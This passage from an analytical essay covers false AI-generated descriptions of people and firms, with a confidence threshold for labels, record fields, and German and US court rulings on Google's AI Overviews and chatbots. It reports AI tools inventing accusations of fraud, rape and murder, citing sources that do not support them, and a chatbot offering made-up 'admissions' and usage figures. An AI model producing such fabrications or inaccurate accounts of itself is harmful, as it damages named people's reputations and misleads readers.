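In the Icelandic test, when the vetted system failed to address a question, 87% of its responses included a statement that the material was insufficient. That is disappointing for a question about EU policy, but it may be the best answer available for a question about a private person. Nobody has a general need for a machine-written description of Jane Roe, and if reliable records don't mention her, the web pages that do may be about someone else or written by someone with a grudge.

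How sure a program should be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the description is true, B the benefit of including it if it is true, and H the harm if it is false. Including it is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

p > H / (B + H).

If wrongly calling someone an accountant does about as much harm as correctly doing so does good, the label needs to be only 50% likely to be true before a program uses it. If wrongly calling someone a fraudster does 50 times as much harm as correctly doing so does good, that label needs to be 98% likely to be true. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the benefit of a true label is sometimes large. Someone about to hand their savings to an adviser needs to know about a fraud conviction, so leaving out a well-documented one would be a serious failure.

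Leaving out a description is usually easy, but it is harder when the reader needs it to tell two people apart. The program should then pick the dullest fact that distinguishes them, such as "Jane Roe, an accountant in Leeds", rather than the most striking thing anyone has written about her.

### What a usable record contains

A program that stores descriptions can apply these rules only if it saves more than the phrase. A record for the PayPal example might look like this, assuming again that the old article dates from 2024.

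| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number for this Alex Chriss and one for PayPal | Keeping namesakes apart |
| Wording | "Chief executive of PayPal" | Keeping words such as "former" or "alleged" attached |
| Source | An article on PayPal's own site | Naming the source, and discounting self-praise |
| Dates | Published 2024; checked August 2026; ended by 1 March 2026 | Choosing the right tense |
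| Type of claim | Office | Deciding what evidence to require |
| Status | Ended; Enrique Lores now holds the post | Preventing reuse as a current description |

Wikidata can record nearly everything in the table. Each item has its own number, and editors can attach references and dates to a statement and rank it as normal, preferred or deprecated. But they often don't explain why they deprecated a statement. Cortés and colleagues found a reason for only 35% of deprecations. Without a reason, a program can't tell whether an entry was false, had merged two people, or was out of date.

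The type of claim matters most when a program writes the sentence. The program could state as fact that someone holds an office if an official list confirms it, name the source of an opinion or leave the opinion out, and require a court record for an accusation of crime.

If a program deletes a false or outdated description, it may collect the phrase again from the same page. It is safer to keep a hidden record that marks the description as false or outdated and gives the reason. The program should also log which answers used a false description, so that somebody can correct any that are still online.

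## Who is legally responsible for a false description

A newspaper that repeats a false accusation can be liable for it, even if it names the original accuser. A search engine that lists a page containing the accusation usually isn't liable, at least until someone complains. An AI system that reads the page and writes its own sentence resembles both, so the legal question is whether the company that runs the system has made the statement itself. Courts in Germany and the United States began to answer this question in 2026.

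### Two publishers and a scam they had nothing to do with

The Regional Court Munich I (LG München I, 2026) gave the most detailed answer in a judgment of 28 May. The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which has 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 and 26 January 2026, this search produced AI Overviews that linked the publishers to fraud.

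One Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing names and web addresses to make the company hard to identify. It ended with advice on what to do. The first source Google listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

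The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that e-mail address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

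Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. German law treats ordinary search results this way. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned that people can't make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't be expected to contact the author of every page. In 2013 the same court held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was responsible for them only once it knew of a possible violation.

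The Munich court found that these reasons don't apply to AI Overviews. People can find pages from the links alone, so they don't need an Overview. Google can also check an Overview by comparing it with the pages it draws on, without contacting anyone.

The court treated the text as Google's own statement, partly because the system had written it in its own words, with its own structure and advice. More importantly, the text included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google weren't responsible for those claims, nobody would be, because the publishers couldn't sue website owners for claims the owners had never written.

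Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that people are normally still responsible for a statement even if readers could disprove it by doing more research. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines, because many people read nothing else. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In the browsing study by Chapekis and colleagues, people rarely clicked on an Overview's sources, which supports the court's view of readers.

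### Opinions and reworded customer reviews

German law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims, because an opinion can't be true or false. The court classed "dubious business practices" and "subscription traps" as mainly opinions but banned them anyway. It reasoned that an opinion deserves less protection when it rests on false facts, in this case the supposed connection with other firms. It also considered that the opinion came from an algorithm and so didn't express any person's conviction. If other courts agree, evaluations such as "untrustworthy" will be riskier for an AI company than for a newspaper columnist.

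Some of the factual claims did have a basis online. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. But the court held that Google had to show the claims were probably true, because they could seriously damage a business, and that reviews by unknown users couldn't show this. Google also couldn't claim to be merely passing the reviews on, because its system had reworded them. This part of the judgment goes furthest, because it makes Google responsible for claims its system took from other people's pages as well as those it invented.

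The court banned eight claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused two other requests, one of which was about a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. The court didn't consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers offered no evidence that it was false.

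The second concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Neither Overview contained this claim explicitly, so it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. Under German law, a court can ban an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact that readers can hardly avoid inferring. By this standard, a program could safely call Bill Clinton "an Arkansas native" in a report about a government contract for an Arkansas company, even though the phrase hints at favouritism.

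The judgment is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants in a fast procedure without a full trial. The court awarded no damages. It also left open whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had already complained. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International, and maintained that the "overwhelming majority" of its Overviews are accurate. A higher court may still change the result.

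### A perfume case that Google won

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary on both decisions, explains that the Overviews mentioned a company's branded perfumes alongside cheaper "scent twins", with links to the sellers. The company accused Google of using its trademarks to promote the imitations. The court disagreed, reasoning that the Overviews stayed close to the ordinary search results, that each statement had a link, and that readers would understand that Google doesn't sell perfume.

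SKW Schwarz argues that the two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because both courts asked whether the text looked like search results or like Google's own statement. The further an answer departs from its sources, the more likely a court is to hold the company responsible for it. This reading is sensible, but the Berlin case is weak evidence about false descriptions because it was a trademark dispute. The issue was whether Google used a brand name to market its own goods or services, not whether the Overviews were true.

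### The right to correction in EU data protection law

The Munich court did not apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, because the claimants were companies and the GDPR protects only people. A person in the same position could use it. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected.

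These duties are broader than defamation law in two ways. They don't depend on who first made the mistake, so on their face they cover a false description copied from a web page as well as an invented one. They also don't require harm to anyone's reputation. For example, a finance director in Paris could ask a company to correct a statement that she still works for her old employer, even though the mistake doesn't make her look bad.

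The owner of a database can change a false entry, but correcting a search-augmented model is harder because it writes a new answer each time. Microsoft's first correction of the claims about Martin Bernklau lasted only days. The company eventually used a prepared response, which can work for one famous case but would be hard to repeat for everyone who complains. Article 5 requires only "reasonable" steps, so companies and regulators can disagree about how much a company must do.

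### Defamation and Section 230 in the United States

In American law, defamation is a false statement of fact that is made to someone other than its subject and harms the subject's reputation. Private individuals usually have to show that the speaker was at least careless. Public figures, such as politicians and well-known activists, have to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It does not require spite. The Munich publishers did not have to prove any fault, because they were asking for an order to stop.

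When the speaker is a company, the claimant has to prove that the individuals responsible for the statement acted with actual malice. This rule suits a newspaper, where an editor approves each article. But Google's staff don't read each AI Overview before it appears, so a claimant's best chance is usually to show that earlier complaints had alerted employees to a false description and they did nothing.

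Section 230, a US federal law, protects websites and search engines from liability for what other people write. It prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". For example, if Google lists a blog post that libels somebody, that person can sue the blogger but not Google, as *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains.

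An AI Overview is different because Google's own system writes the text. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer say in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. This is probably right for claims that a system invents, since no other provider supplied the information, but it is less clear for claims taken from a web page.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and later dropped that case. He sued Google in October 2025.

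Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, a shooting, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck also alleges that the tools made up their sources. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Google's argument deserves some weight, because a false statement does little harm to someone's reputation if they coaxed it out of a chatbot themselves and nobody else saw it.

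On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claimant could win if the allegations were true. Delaware's test is especially generous because the claimant's success only has to be possible, not probable.

That standard mattered a great deal. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on a system he accused of constant falsehoods. Adams accepted the figure for now, because the system might have kept count and reported the number correctly. The judge also accepted, for now, an alleged "admission" by the AI that it had a built-in bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

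Neither output is good evidence, because both could be as false as the statements in the complaint. A chatbot normally has no access to records of its conversations with other users, and it may generate whatever text seems to fit the current conversation.

Starbuck's complaints to Google are more promising evidence. He raised the problem publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The second letter came two days before the first of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same false claims and reached staff who could have stopped those claims, they would help to prove actual malice. The court has not seen the letters and doesn't yet know what was in them.

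The ruling also doesn't settle the main legal questions. Google assumed, for the purposes of its request, that AI output can be defamatory, and the opinion doesn't discuss Section 230.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case concerns ordinary Google searches. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. He was serving a ten-year sentence when he agreed, in exchange for a pardon, to help the FBI gather evidence against a fellow prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

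Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole, in one case for the murders of three women. Two of these appeared in response to a search for his net worth. They cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claims. The system may have confused Keene with Hall, much as Copilot confused Bernklau with the defendants in his articles.

On 14 September 2026, federal judge Thomas Durkin let Keene pursue his claims about three of four Overviews, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which prints long extracts from the decision. The fourth Overview stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to what he had admitted.

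Google argued, as it had in Munich, that users could check the linked page. Durkin replied that none of the cases Google cited showed that a link to correct information cures a false statement. In his view, a citation makes readers less likely to check, because it suggests the Overview is summarising facts from that page.

Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 ruling from Georgia. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Riehl had seen several warnings and had received invented answers from ChatGPT before. Durkin considered this very different from a Google search, because someone who looks up a person's net worth wants facts and has not set out to use an AI system.

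Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It adds Overviews from June to September 2026, including one that described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that the company apologised. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene must prove actual malice because he counts as a limited public figure, and that his complaints to Google are central to his attempt to prove it.

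Both American decisions only allow a case to proceed, and neither Starbuck nor Keene has yet proved his allegations. Durkin's ruling is the better sign that such a claim could succeed, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware requires only that it be possible.

### Invented descriptions and copied ones

In all three defamation cases, the people suing object mainly to claims that they say no source had made about them. Amani and colleagues found that such claims are common in AI answers. The law may treat a case differently if the system accurately copied a false description, for example by repeating "fraudster" from a page whose author made up the accusation.

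| How the false description reached the reader | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The system invented it, or took it from a page about someone else | The Munich court treated it as Google's own statement | Starbuck and Keene may proceed with their claims |
| The system reworded a false claim from a page about the right person | The Munich court treated it as Google's own statement if it was damaging and Google couldn't support it | Neither Starbuck's case nor Keene's has settled this |
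| The search engine showed the page's own words under a link | The search engine has to act after notice of an obvious violation | Section 230 generally protects the search engine |

Most planted accusations would fall into the middle row. The Munich court dealt with that situation when it considered the customer reviews, but the same Overviews also contained invented claims. Another court might be more lenient if an Overview summarised its sources accurately and added nothing.

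In the United States, Google could argue that Section 230 covers a faithful summary, because the information still comes from somebody else even if the wording is Google's. A claimant could reply that the system chose the claim, removed its context and presented it as fact. Suppose a page reads "My former partner Jane Roe is a fraudster", and the AI answer reads "Jane Roe is a fraudster". Readers of the answer can't see that the accuser is a former partner who might have a grudge. Google would probably have a stronger defence under Section 230 if the answer quoted the page and named its author.

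Whoever wrote the false page is usually liable too. But someone who plants a description may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, which makes the AI company a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

### Disclaimers, and whether systems will stop naming businesses

Google argued to Durkin that readers wouldn't take its AI Overviews as statements of fact because they come with a warning that they "may include mistakes". Both American judges left this argument for later because the complaints didn't include the disclaimer, and in Keene's case the two sides disagree about whether it appeared at all. Keene's lawyer ran test searches and didn't find the disclaimer.

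A prominent warning should count in a company's favour, as it did in the Georgia case. But if the same warning appears beside every answer, readers know from it that some descriptions are false but not which ones. Google also describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information", which gives people a reason to trust what they read there.

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that companies couldn't use AI in search at all if they were liable for what the AI wrote. The court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this, and the claim seems exaggerated, but liability could plausibly discourage companies from providing some useful answers. An AI company earns little from a single description and could lose a great deal from a false one. Suppose one description in a million leads to a legal bill of €200,000. The average cost is then 20 cents per description, which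 may be more than the company earns from it.

If AI companies were liable for false descriptions, their cheapest response might be to stop describing small firms and little-known people, which their systems are more likely to get wrong. Lawful businesses would then lose customers even though nobody had found fault with them. People checking a company that really was a scam might also find no warning.

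The publishers' case suggests that companies have other options. After the complaint, Google's Overviews still named the publisher but distinguished it from the dubious company. The court proposed comparing each Overview with its source pages. That check would also have caught the false connection between the publisher and the company, because none of the pages mentioned it.

That check would not catch a false description that the system had copied correctly, because the answer and the page would match. For copied descriptions, it may be better to make a company liable only if it fails to act on a specific complaint. This would give companies less reason to leave out honest descriptions before anyone complains. But businesses that cheat their customers could use complaints to suppress accurate warnings, so companies would have to investigate each complaint before removing anything. They would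 also have to make sure the correction lasted. Keene alleges that new false Overviews about him appeared more than a year after Google apologised for the first ones.
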